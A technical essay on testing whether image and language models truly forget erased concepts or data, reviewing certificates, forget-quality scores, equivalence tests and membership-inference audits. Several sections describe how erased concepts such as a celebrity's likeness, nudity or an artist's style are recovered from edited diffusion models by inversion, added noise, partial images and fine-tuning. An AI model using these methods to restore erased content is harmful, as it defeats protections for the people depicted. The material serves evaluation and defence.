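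This is correct if the claim concerns only those 600 prompts. With the prompts fixed, the remaining randomness is independent, and the inequality bounds the average leak rate over their neighbourhoods. The bound does not extend to other prompts the tester might have chosen. Points near the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the effective sample size for a claim about prompts in general.

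A cautious tester could treat each prompt's average result as one measurement. With 714 prompts, the margins in the worked example would grow from 0.005 to 0.070 for text and from 0.015 to 0.062 for pictures. The bound would rise from 73.7% to 96%, making it almost uninformative. This approach still assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful for the celebrity prompts because they are rewordings of one template.

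The embedding classifier's error rate raises a similar doubt. The program picks points near this classifier's decision boundary, where classifiers usually make most of their mistakes. The bound requires the error rate on those points, and a rate measured on ordinary prompts would probably be too low.

Hoeffding's inequality is also inefficient when leaks are rare, because its margin doesn't shrink as the observed rate approaches zero. A tester would need about 1.5 million pictures to get a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. The exact method that Scholten and colleagues used for language models gives an upper bound of 0.1% after about 3,000 outputs with no leaks. Using the exact method instead would make the certificate's margins much smaller for a good removal, but the classifier errors would remain.

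### Using the certificate alongside a search

Still, unlike an attack success rate, the certificate puts an upper bound on a defined leak rate, at a stated confidence, and accounts for the judge's mistakes. It also tests inputs that lie between and around the written prompts. It takes 25 minutes per concept on one graphics card, compared with 40 and 114 minutes for the two slower search methods.

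It is most informative when the bound is low. For celebrities removed from SD-Turbo with CoGFD, the bound was 9.5% and the best attack reached 8.6%. If the classifiers were sound, the leak rate near those prompts was at most moderate, and three searches found little more. But 9.5% is still 95 times the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the ordinary-use claim for Holm.

A tester should publish the parts of the bound separately, because the same total can have different causes. Suppose Holm receives a certificate of 20%, with 17 points from classifier errors and margins, 2 from steering failures and 1 from marked pictures. Most of the 20% then reflects the limits of the test, and the next step is to look at the marked pictures. If 15 of the 20 points came from marked pictures instead, she would have good reason to think that the model still draws her.

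## Testing whether the target can be recovered from the weights

Besides typing prompts, anyone who has downloaded an edited model can give it a half-finished picture, change how it removes noise, choose the starting noise, or train it further. Testers use the same techniques to check the recovery claim. For Vera Holm, the claim is that nobody with the weights can recover her faster than they could teach her to a model that never learned her.

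### Two accounts of erasure

Lu and colleagues describe two ways in which an edit could stop a model from drawing a target. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the prompt no longer leads to the target, but the model could still draw it if something else led there. In *destruction-based removal*, the target itself becomes improbable, whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

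$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x).$$

Avoidance lowers $p(c \mid x)$, the fit between the picture $x$ and the words $c$, while destruction lowers $p(x)$, the probability that the model generates such a picture. Either can make the model pass a test that uses prompts naming Holm, but only destruction would help against someone who has the weights.

To find out which account fits, Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods were Unified Concept Editing, two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion, RECE, STEREO, gradient ascent and Task Vector. RECE repeats a fast weight edit to catch what the previous round missed. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and erases those too. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the target less likely. Task Vector trains a copy to draw more of the target, then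 moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the target. The last column gives the share in which it found unrelated concepts that the model was supposed to keep. ESD-x is the version of Erased Stable Diffusion that retrains only the cross-attention layers.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Half-finished picture | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Guidance and noise | Unrelated concepts |
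|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 52.2% |

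### What the probes do

In the test with half-finished pictures, the unedited model ran the first ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the other 40. When the edited model had been changed with Unified Concept Editing, the classifier found the target in 62.1% of images, which is most of the 78.0% rate when the unedited model ran all 50 steps.

In a second test of visual context, the edited model filled a hole cut in a picture of the target. The classifier recognised the target in 62–69% of the completed images for every method, against 77.7% for the unedited model. The classifier's input also included the untouched part of the picture, so these figures mean little. CLIP similarity inside the hole, a better guide, was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for Unified Concept Editing and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector scored 25.9, close to the weaker methods, although it had been far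 more resistant than they were to a search for inputs that recover the target.

The noise probe adds random noise after each denoising step so that generation can depart from its usual path. Lu and colleagues ran it several times and kept the image most similar to the target, which raises the rate somewhat. Their results with ordinary samplers are more worrying for Holm. A standard sampler that adds only the usual amount of noise produced the target in 17% of images after Unified Concept Editing and 20% after ESD-x. Unless the selection of images explains the difference, a company that tests with a deterministic sampler could miss images of the target that users would see after changing one common setting.

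They also argue, correctly, that a model with traces of a concept has a nonzero chance of drawing it when extra noise is added. But enough Gaussian noise gives any image model, even an untrained one, a nonzero chance of drawing anything, so only the size of the chance can be evidence.

Classifier guidance uses a small classifier that recognises the target in unfinished pictures. At each step, Lu and colleagues nudged the picture in the direction that made this classifier more confident, and they tried 24 nudge strengths. When they also added extra noise, models edited with Unified Concept Editing and ESD-x produced the target almost as well as the unedited model.

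The last probe examines what the model generates in place of the target. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the edit, models edited with gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to generate one consistent replacement, while those edited with Erased Stable Diffusion generated varied ones. They expected this because a model still guided toward a destroyed concept should repeatedly generate the same nearby concept. They also acknowledge that avoidance can produce a consistent replacement. Unified Concept Editing should often do so because it maps the target's name to a substitute.

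Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence for this is good for Unified Concept Editing and ESD-x, which failed nearly every test. The results for the two most resistant methods, gradient ascent and STEREO, are harder to interpret. Both drew unrelated concepts recognisably in only about 52% of images, so some of their resistance may be due to general damage to the model.

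The high numbers may partly reflect information supplied by the tests, because the half-finished picture came from a model that had learned the target and the guiding classifier was trained on examples of it. A model that was never trained on churches but could draw other buildings well might also finish a half-drawn church. The study compares the edited models with the unedited one and with each other, but not with a model that never learned the target.

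### Finding the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, each block of starting noise leads to one picture. *Inversion* runs this process backwards, from a given picture to noise that would produce it. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues applied inversion to models edited with nine removal methods to erase nudity, Van Gogh's style or one of four kinds of object. For every combination of method and concept, they found noise from which the edited model rebuilt pictures of the erased concept, generally with a typical pixel error below about 6% of the brightness range. They also found at least ten distinct blocks of noise for each picture they tried by starting the search from unrelated photographs.

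Finding starting noise that makes the model produce the target shows very little alone. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise consists of $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture that the decoder turns into pixels. The noise is therefore large enough to encode the whole picture, and the model may only be reconstructing the target from the noise, not from its weights.

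Rusanovsky and colleagues deal with this by asking whether the noise looks like noise that a sampler would really draw. Their score for a block $z$ of $D$ numbers is its negative log-likelihood,

$$\frac{D}{2}\ln 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2,$$

which is about 23,250 on average for true random noise, with a standard deviation of 91. In one of their examples, a model edited to remove nudity, the noise for erased pictures averaged 24,400. That is some 12 standard deviations too high, so nobody would draw it by accident. But the noise for ordinary photographs averaged 24,900, which is even further out. They therefore divide the erased pictures' distance from random noise by the ordinary photographs' distance. A good removal should give a large ratio. The largest they found was 2.49, for parachutes after Erased Stable Diffusion, and many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one.

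The score depends only on the overall size of the noise, so a block of the right size would pass even if it contained a faint portrait of Holm.

The ratio is also the wrong test of a never-learned claim. A model that never learned Holm should rebuild her photograph about as well as a photograph of any other woman, so its ratio should be near 1, but so should the ratio of a model that retains her likeness perfectly. A high ratio would suggest that the edit had made the model unusually bad at rebuilding her face, which is different from never having learned it.

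Rusanovsky and colleagues considered whether inversion is too powerful. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model rebuilt the scrambled picture badly, with a typical pixel error of about 18%, and the noise it recovered was less likely, so inversion cannot reproduce every image. But a scrambled church is much stranger than an unfamiliar face, which is the case that matters here.

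### Taylor Swift from an untrained network

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing kind of control, with alarming results. They replaced the denoiser with an untrained one that had random weights, then used inversion on 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and 50 in Van Gogh's style. They counted a recovery when a classifier recognised the target in the rebuilt picture.

| Procedure, on the untrained network | Taylor Swift | Van Gogh |
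|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 86% | 48% |
| TINA (their earlier method) | 88% | 60% |
| TINA with a noisier starting point | 60% | 28% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA corrects the small errors that build up during standard inversion. This made it a better attack on edited models, but also slightly better at "recovering" Swift from a network that had never been trained on images of her. Because the procedure could reach an 88% success rate with no likeness to find, the same rate on an edited model would not be strong evidence that her likeness had survived.

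The untrained network gave itself away through the size of the intermediate pictures. If $z_0$ is the compressed picture and $z_t$ the same picture after $t$ steps of added noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the picture. The size should therefore drift towards $D$, the value for pure noise. In the untrained network it went the other way. TINA+ penalises any step at which the size falls more than ten standard deviations below its expected value, and it starts from a picture that already contains some real noise.

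Xiang and colleagues then applied TINA+ to edited models. In models edited with Erased Stable Diffusion, it recovered Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert in 94–98% of pictures. In models edited with STEREO, it recovered them in 94%, 46% and 64% of pictures, respectively, although five prompt-based attacks had recovered none of the three. The researchers take this as evidence that STEREO cut the link between the text and the faces but left the faces in the model.

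That may be right, but an untrained network is too easy a control to settle it, because it can't draw any face. A model trained on millions of pictures of faces, but none of Swift, can draw faces well, and TINA+ gives it a picture of Swift as a target. People routinely use inversion to edit their own photographs, most of which were never in any training set. TINA+ might therefore recover Swift as easily from a model that never learned her face as from an edited one. The 0% is also not an independent result, because the penalty was designed to stop the failure seen in untrained networks. No recoveries in 50 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 5.8%.

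An easy additional control would be to run TINA+ on the same edited model with pictures of people who cannot have been in its training data. The 94% rate for Swift would be almost no evidence of a surviving likeness if TINA+ also rebuilt recognisable images of these strangers 90% of the time, but much stronger evidence if it did so only 10% of the time.

### Bringing concepts back by fine-tuning

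*Erased or Dormant?* trained the edited model further in two ways, either by showing it a few pictures of the target or by reversing the training goal of Erased Stable Diffusion. The table gives the average recognition rate across ten kinds of object, which was 74.9% before any editing.

| Removal method | After removal | After training on pictures | After reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
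| Unified Concept Editing | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

These are large recoveries from 500 steps of training on pictures or about 200 steps of reversed training. But the study has no control model that never learned the objects, and some of the results look like new learning. The original model drew recognisable chain saws in 77% of images, and this rose to 98.5% after Unified Concept Editing and training on pictures. For Caravaggio's style after Erased Stable Diffusion, the similarity score rose to 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. Recovering what was erased can't explain a score above the original model's, so much of that style probably came from the new pictures.

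Reversed training needs no pictures, which seems to make it better evidence, but its strength depends on which model supplies the predictions that the edited model learns to copy. The formula in *Erased or Dormant?* uses a different symbol for that model than for the edited one, which suggests it is the original, but the discussion of results refers to signals inside the edited model. If the original model supplies the predictions, the procedure copies the concept from a model that still has it, so we would expect the recognition rate to return almost exactly to its old level.

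The reported recovery times, about four minutes with pictures and six with reversed training, also measure only how long the training took to run. They are for cassette players, which even the original model drew recognisably in only 6.75% of images, so they don't show how quickly a lost ability returned.

### Recovery speed as evidence

To test the recovery claim, the tester gives the edited model and a reference model (the control) the same further training. Suppose the edited model retains some information about Holm and can draw her after 20 training steps, while the control needs 200. (All the numbers here are invented.) Before the comparison, the tester has to define "draws Holm", for instance as people confirming her likeness in half of 100 new images set in scenes absent from the training photographs. Otherwise a model could pass by memorising those photographs. Both models must get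 the same photographs, the same settings and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. If the tester tries 30 settings on the edited model and keeps the fastest, but tries only one on the control, the edited model will probably draw her sooner even if it retains nothing about her.

One run of each is not enough, because training speed varies with the random seed and the choice of photographs. With five runs of each, the results might be:

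- Edited model: 15, 18, 20, 24 and 30 steps
- Control: 140, 170, 200, 260 and 320 steps

The slowest edited run finished far ahead of the fastest control run. If the two models learned at the same speed, the chance of all five edited runs finishing first would be 1 in 252. With three runs of each, it would be 1 in 20, which is rather weak evidence. Comparing the average log step counts gives a speed ratio of about 10, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 15.5. If the edited runs had ranged from 20 to 250 steps, a comparison of one edited run at 20 steps with one control run at 200 could easily have reflected luck.

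Repeated runs show that these two models differ, but not that the difference is specific to Holm. The edited model might learn any new face faster. To check, the tester trains both models on images of several women of Holm's age and appearance who were not in either model's training data.

| Median steps needed | Holm | Unfamiliar women |
|---|---|---|
| Edited model | 20 | 180 |
| Control | 200 | 190 |

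The edited model learns about Holm nine times faster than about strangers, while the control learns about both at the same speed. Leftover information about Holm is by far the most likely explanation. If the edited model had also needed only 20 steps for the strangers, its speed with Holm would not be evidence that it had retained information about her.

Comparing Holm with strangers is useful even without a control model. If the model learns to draw Holm faster than any of 19 comparable women, the probability of that result would be 1 in 20 if she were no different from them. The comparison is fair only if the photographs are equally good and the women are equally easy to draw. Holm, a presenter with professional portraits, may have an advantage on both counts.

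Equal speeds are weaker evidence than a large difference, because the edit may have left Holm's likeness in place but made the weights around it harder to train, cancelling out the head start. An edited model that needs 600 steps when the control needs 200 almost certainly has such an obstacle, and a different training method might get around it. The tester should therefore also try the procedure on another presenter whom the company has hidden with a deliberately shallow edit, such as one that only redirects the name. If that presenter doesn't come back quickly either, the test could not have detected Holm's likeness even if it had survived.

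## Comparing with a model that never learned the target

The never-learned claim uses the reference model as the standard, not just as a control as in the recovery claim. The tester therefore has to measure how much the tested model differs from the reference model and decide how small a difference is acceptable.

### Forget quality

Retraining a large model for every test would be too expensive, so *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses fictitious authors who were absent from existing models' training data. Producing a reference model then takes only a second fine-tuning run that leaves out the authors to be removed. The benchmark tests the removal of 2, 10 or 20 authors, with 20 questions about each.

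For each question, the tester computes the truth ratio mentioned earlier:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}.$$

The correct answer is a paraphrase of the one used in training, and the five wrong answers follow the same template. If the paraphrase gives an author's genre as historical fiction, a wrong answer might give it as romance. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that answers don't score lower just for being long. A model that assigns the correct answer an average probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3 has a ratio of 0.5, and a model that doesn't know the answer tends to have a higher ratio.

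The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test then compares the edited model's ratios with the reference model's. For every value $x$, it takes the share of each model's ratios that are at or below $x$. The test statistic $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares. Maini and colleagues convert $D$ into a p-value, which they call *forget quality*. They interpret a high value as strong forgetting.

The measure is still in use. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) treats a p-value above 0.05 as a pass.

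### Failing to find a difference

A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference between the models. The models may be alike, or the test may have used too few questions to detect a difference. With $n$ questions per model, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$.

| Authors removed | Questions per model | Smallest significant gap | p-value for a gap of 0.20 |
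|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.304 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.136 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.096 | 0.0000002 |

A model with a gap of 0.20 passes comfortably with 40 questions but clearly fails with 200, so a developer could raise its forget quality score by asking it fewer questions.

On the smallest Llama model that Turani and colleagues tested, their method got a p-value of 0.77 when it removed two authors and 0.0014 when it removed ten. They attribute the drop to larger removals being harder and to the larger sample giving the test more power. Working backwards from the p-values, we find that the largest gap grew only from about 0.15 to 0.19. With the first test's 40 questions, a gap of 0.19 would have given a p-value of about 0.5, which suggests that most of the drop came from the larger sample.

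The p-values are probably also too high in general. The KS test assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so the two sets of ratios differ less by chance than independent samples would. Maini and colleagues compared three reference models, each trained without a different number of authors, and all six p-values were above 0.76. If the models were equivalent and the test well calibrated, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The high values are only a hint of poor calibration, because the six comparisons overlap.

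A broken model can also pass this comparison. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to correct and wrong answers, which gives it the same truth ratios as a model that never learned the target. In the tests by Turani and colleagues, a method called PDU passed with a p-value of 0.58 after its model's output had become partly incoherent.

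Their own method passed the same test with a forget quality of 0.92 without removing anything from the weights. It compares each question with the forgotten material and, if they are similar enough, rotates the model's internal signals away from that material. Like other steering methods, it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights, so a high forget quality is no evidence for the recovery claim.

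The score also depends on which correct answer the tester uses. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove two authors from a Llama model with gradient ascent. The model's forget quality rose from about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$, a large improvement, but in the printed examples it still recited the original answers word for word. When they computed the score with those original answers instead of paraphrases, it fell to about $10^{-31}$. That figure is odd, because a KS test with 40 answers per model cannot produce a p-value below about $10^{-23}$. Even so, the removal almost certainly failed, because the model still recited the answers.

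Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, tested whether the p-value follows how much a model has learned. They trained ten models on 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of their data about fictitious people, and compared each with the model trained on all of it. A good measure should show the models getting steadily closer to the fully trained one, but the p-value was the same at 10% and 20% and out of order around 60% and 80%. When the number of questions is fixed, the p-value is just the largest gap on another scale, so the problem is either the use of the largest gap or chance differences between single training runs.

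They switched to the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the whole of both distributions, and subtracted it from 1 so that a perfect match scores 1. This distance doesn't depend on sample size in the way a p-value does, but it is hard to interpret alone. In their main comparison, the model scored 0.85 before any unlearning, and none of the 11 methods scored higher. A developer who reported 0.84 without the unedited model's score would appear to have done well.

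### Reversing the hypotheses

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one. They use an *equivalence test*, which assumes that the two drugs differ by at least a stated margin unless the data show otherwise. A study that is too small or noisy to rule out a difference that large therefore fails the test.

In the imagined case, the tester can apply this to the corrected leak rate, which was 1.3% with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The starting assumption is that the edited model draws Vera Holm at a rate equal to the margin or higher. The tester rejects it if the one-sided 95% upper limit is below the margin. That limit is

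$$1.3\% + 1.645 \times 1.6\% \approx 3.9\%,$$

so the model passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 2.

With an ordinary significance test, the company would be more likely to pass if it generated fewer images. Suppose the model draws Holm in 10% of images and the company generates only 50. More than half the time, the test would show no significant excess over the background rate, and the company could report "no difference from a model that never learned her". In an equivalence test, 50 images would give such a wide interval that the model would almost certainly fail.

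The company has to fix the margin before it sees the data. Otherwise it could compute the limit of 3.9%, announce a margin of 4 points and pass. The margin should also reflect the harm. A margin of 5 points would allow 50 pictures of Holm in every 1,000 images, which she is unlikely to accept.

Tight margins need large samples. If the model never drew Holm, a test with 1,000 images would pass it 94% of the time with a margin of 5 points but only 36% of the time with a margin of 2. Raising that 36% to 80% would take about 3,700 images. So failing a tight margin is not evidence that the model leaks. For the ordinary-use limit of 1 in 1,000, the tester would need about 1.5 million images, which is a good reason to have people check the flagged images instead of relying on the correction.

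These calculations treat the recogniser's false match rate as known. If the tester estimated it from 500 pictures of strangers, the upper limit rises from 3.9% to 5.7%, and the model fails even with the 5-point margin.

To support the never-learned claim, the tester also needs a limit in the other direction, because too few matches can reveal an edit too. Testers usually run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the permitted range. Here the lower limit is −1.3 points, so the model would pass if the permitted range were −5 to +5 points.

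The same approach works for truth ratios. A rough upper limit on the true gap is the observed gap plus the smallest significant gap. The p-value of 0.77 that Turani and colleagues reported corresponds to an observed gap of 0.15, so the limit is $0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45$. Forty questions are too few to establish that the true gap is below 0.10, because the limit would be 0.30 even if the observed gap were zero.

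### When honest retraining fails the test

A large enough sample creates the opposite problem. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories, and tried to make them forget ten randomly chosen pictures. They also retrained classifiers from scratch without those ten. For some of these, they used slightly different settings from the reference models, either half as many passes through the data or batches twice as large. The retrained models never saw the ten pictures, so a test of forgetting should pass them.

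To compare two kinds of model, they described each model by ten numbers and computed the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). This uses a similarity function $k$, which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If $x$ and $x'$ come from models of the first kind, and $y$ and $y'$ from models of the second, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

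When the two kinds are identical, models are as similar across kinds as within them, so the result is zero. A positive value means models resemble their own kind more than the other kind.

With 500 models of each kind in every test, the MMD test rejected everything, including the models that had actually been retrained. The second column below gives the results of a test that tolerates a small difference, and the third gives those of a relative test, explained after the table. The percentages appear to come from ten repetitions.

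| How the model forgot the pictures | Rejected as different | Rejected as different, with a tolerance | Rejected as closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the other pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning influential neurons | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Weakening important weights (SSD) | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Training on random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining for half as long | 100% | 100% | 0% |
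| Retraining with larger batches | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The tolerance made the test worse in one respect, because models retrained without the pictures for half as long failed every time, while pruned models, which start from a model that has seen the pictures, usually passed. The test measures every difference between two models, and a change in training time can affect the result more than training on ten pictures.

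Ribero and colleagues say that the fault lies in the hypothesis, not in the test. Ideally, the tester would ask whether the edited model matches any model that could have been trained without the pictures, under any settings, but they consider a practical test of this an open problem. Ordinary variation among retrained models also matters when choosing the margin in an equivalence test, because an honest company will fail if the margin is narrower than that variation. The tester should therefore retrain with several reasonable settings and measure the variation before choosing the margin.

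### Closer to the retrained model than to the original

The relative test that Ribero and colleagues propose involves three kinds of model. If $U$ is the edited model, $R$ the retrained one and $O$ the original, the hypothesis under test is

$$\text{MMD}(U,R) \le \text{MMD}(U,O).$$

Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the edited model is still closer to the original than to the retrained one. Retraining without the target passed the test every time. Of the four approximate methods, only training on random labels passed. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of these methods, so the results do not rank the full methods.

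This is a sensible way to catch clear failures, but a pass is weak evidence of removal. As with forget quality, the null hypothesis is that the removal worked, so a small sample makes the test easier to pass. With only ten repetitions, a rejection rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

Being closer to the retrained model than to the original is a weak standard. The company's original model drew Holm in about 80% of images, and a model that never learned her would draw her in practically none. Judged on leak rates alone, an edited model that still draws her in 39% of images would pass, because 39% is closer to zero than to 80%. A badly damaged model that is far from both could also pass if it were slightly further from the original.

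A stricter version would again reverse the hypotheses. The tester could assume that the edited model's distance from the retrained model is at least a tenth of the original model's distance from it, and claim removal only if a test rejects that assumption. The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, but readers could see it and dispute it.

Cho and colleagues compared distances of this kind for image models. They trained Stable Diffusion on pictures in many artistic styles, trained reference models without Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, and used several methods to erase one of the three styles at a time. Their measure, FADE, asks how much more probable each model finds its own outputs than the other model does:

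$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\left[\log\frac{p_R(x)}{p_U(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim U}\left[\log\frac{p_U(x)}{p_R(x)}\right].$$

The table gives the distance from a reference model.

| Model | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reference model with a new seed | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Unedited model | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| Edited with Erased Stable Diffusion | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
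| Edited with EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |

A style classifier failed to recognise the erased style in 98–100% of the images from these two methods, yet both edits moved the model further from one that never learned the style. When asked for a Van Gogh, the reference models consistently drew in another recognisable style, with brown and blue colours and wavy backgrounds, whereas the edited models drew pictures with no particular style. This difference may explain why the edits moved the model further away, and anyone who knows about it can tell that someone erased Van Gogh.

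These numbers are approximate because image models do not give exact probabilities. Cho and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the denoiser's errors and had to assume that the estimates are off by a similar amount for both models. FADE can also become very large if one model produces even a few outputs that have almost zero probability under the other. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the distances between reference models are so much smaller than the rest.

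A painter's estate that wants no more imitations would probably be content with plain pictures, but they are evidence against the never-learned claim.

### Why exact equivalence may be unattainable

Some removal methods may be unable to meet the standard. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider *local* methods, which use only the data to forget and ignore the rest of the training history. Gradient ascent is the simplest example. Developers usually train a language model in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety. Two models trained in the same stages but in different orders have different weights, but a local method treats them the same way.

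In a simplified setting, linear regression, Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent widens the gap between two such models. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between their weights before unlearning. After $t$ steps it is

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0,$$

where $M$ depends on the step size and the data to forget. In the directions that these data affect, each step multiplies the difference by more than 1. If the factor is 1.1, the difference grows 117-fold in 50 steps. When two edited models are a distance $d$ apart, at least one of them must be $d/2$ or more from any given reference model. Eventually, therefore, they cannot both match it.

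The theorem alone is not very worrying, because gradient ascent ruins any model if it continues long enough, and developers stop early. In the more relevant experiments, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on four data sets, varying only when the safety training came in the sequence, and then tried to remove that training. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the trained refusals by 14.9 when safety training had come first and by only 2.9 when it had come last. The models generally forgot material most slowly when they had learned it last.

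Without the safety stage, all four sequences contain the same three stages in the same order, so a single retrained model would be the right target for all of them, which makes the comparison fair. However, the experiments compare the edited models only with one another, so they do not show how close the best one came to a retrained model.

The theorem does not cover methods that also use the retained data, methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training, or procedures with a mathematical guarantee. Unified Concept Editing, for example, has a term that protects other concepts, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. A company that uses a local method should probably make a narrower claim than that its model matches one that never learned the target. The theorem does not excuse a model that fails to meet the claim the company made.

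### Ranking the edited model among reference models

Even two reference models can disagree a good deal. Cho and colleagues asked three of them, trained with different seeds, for the profession of a fictitious author's father. None of the models had seen the answer, so all of them guessed, and they favoured the same kinds of job, such as dermatologist or photographer. But the first model found "a professional videographer" about 180 times as probable as the third did. (The examples are the first model's favourite answers, which exaggerates the difference.)

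With several reference models, the tester can use ranks to allow for such differences. MoME, from October 2026, calibrates by rank against reference models. In the simplest form of rank calibration, the tester measures how far each model is from the others and ranks the models by distance. If the edited model were just another member of the group, it would be equally likely to take any rank, so with 19 reference models it would be the most distant by chance 1 time in 20.

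Ranks put measures with different units on the same scale and need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They also adjust automatically for variation in training, as long as the reference models cover a realistic range of settings. If all 19 reference models use the same settings, a model retrained without the target but with a different batch size could still rank last.

A company that trains too few reference models cannot fail the test. With five, the edited model would come last by chance 1 time in 6, so even the worst possible result would not be significant at the 5% level. A middle rank does not prove equivalence either, since the measure may miss the difference that matters. Rank also does not show how far apart the models are, so the last of 20 could differ slightly or enormously from the rest.

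### Auditing the removal of training data

If Holm objects to the company's use of her photographs, and not to the pictures the model makes, the claim to test is about training data. The standard definition is *(ε, δ)-unlearning*. It describes a procedure instead of a single model, because training involves chance and would give a different model each time. Let $U$ be the model that results from training on everything and then unlearning the photographs, and $R$ the model that results from training without them. The procedure satisfies the definition if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

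$$P(U \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(R \in S) + \delta,$$

and if the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much more probable any result can become, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical.

This limits every possible detector. Suppose an auditor's test flags models that seem to have trained on Holm's photographs, and it wrongly flags 1% of models that never did. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the test can flag at most $e \times 1\% \approx 2.7\%$ of the unlearned models. At $\varepsilon = 3$ the limit is 20%, and above about 4.6 it exceeds 100%, which is no restriction.

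The auditor's test is usually a *membership inference attack*, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack described earlier, is one example. The auditor runs the unlearning procedure many times and counts how often the test sets off an alarm. Suppose 300 of 1,000 unlearned models and 10 of 1,000 retrained ones do so. The ratio of the two rates is 30, and its logarithm, 3.4, is an estimate of the smallest $\varepsilon$ the procedure could have. Allowing for chance in both counts lowers this to 2.7, with 95% confidence, so a company that had promised $\varepsilon = 1$ would have broken its promise.

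An auditor published in July 2026 produced lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ that often exceeded 50 for methods without a certified guarantee. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 offers no protection, because it allows a result to be $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as probable under one procedure as under the other. Counting alarms alone could not establish such a bound, since even a perfect detector with no false alarms among 1,000 retrained models would show only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 5.6. Bounds above 50 must also depend on assumptions, for instance about the shape of the score distributions. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the conclusion that these methods fall far short of a useful guarantee.

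### What a passed audit leaves open

The definition covers every set of results, but an audit covers only the detectors its designers thought of. One good detector is enough to refute the guarantee, while a failed attempt may only mean that the detector was weak.

Dontsov and colleagues trained 256 face recognisers on pictures of fictitious people, made them forget 20 of those people, and tested them with two attacks. A model never trained on those 20 scores 0.50 on both attacks. After forgetting with a method called Twins, the score was 0.54 on the simpler attack, which looks almost perfect, but 0.73 on the other, a version of LiRA that treats each example separately. An auditor who ran only the simpler attack would have missed most of the evidence.

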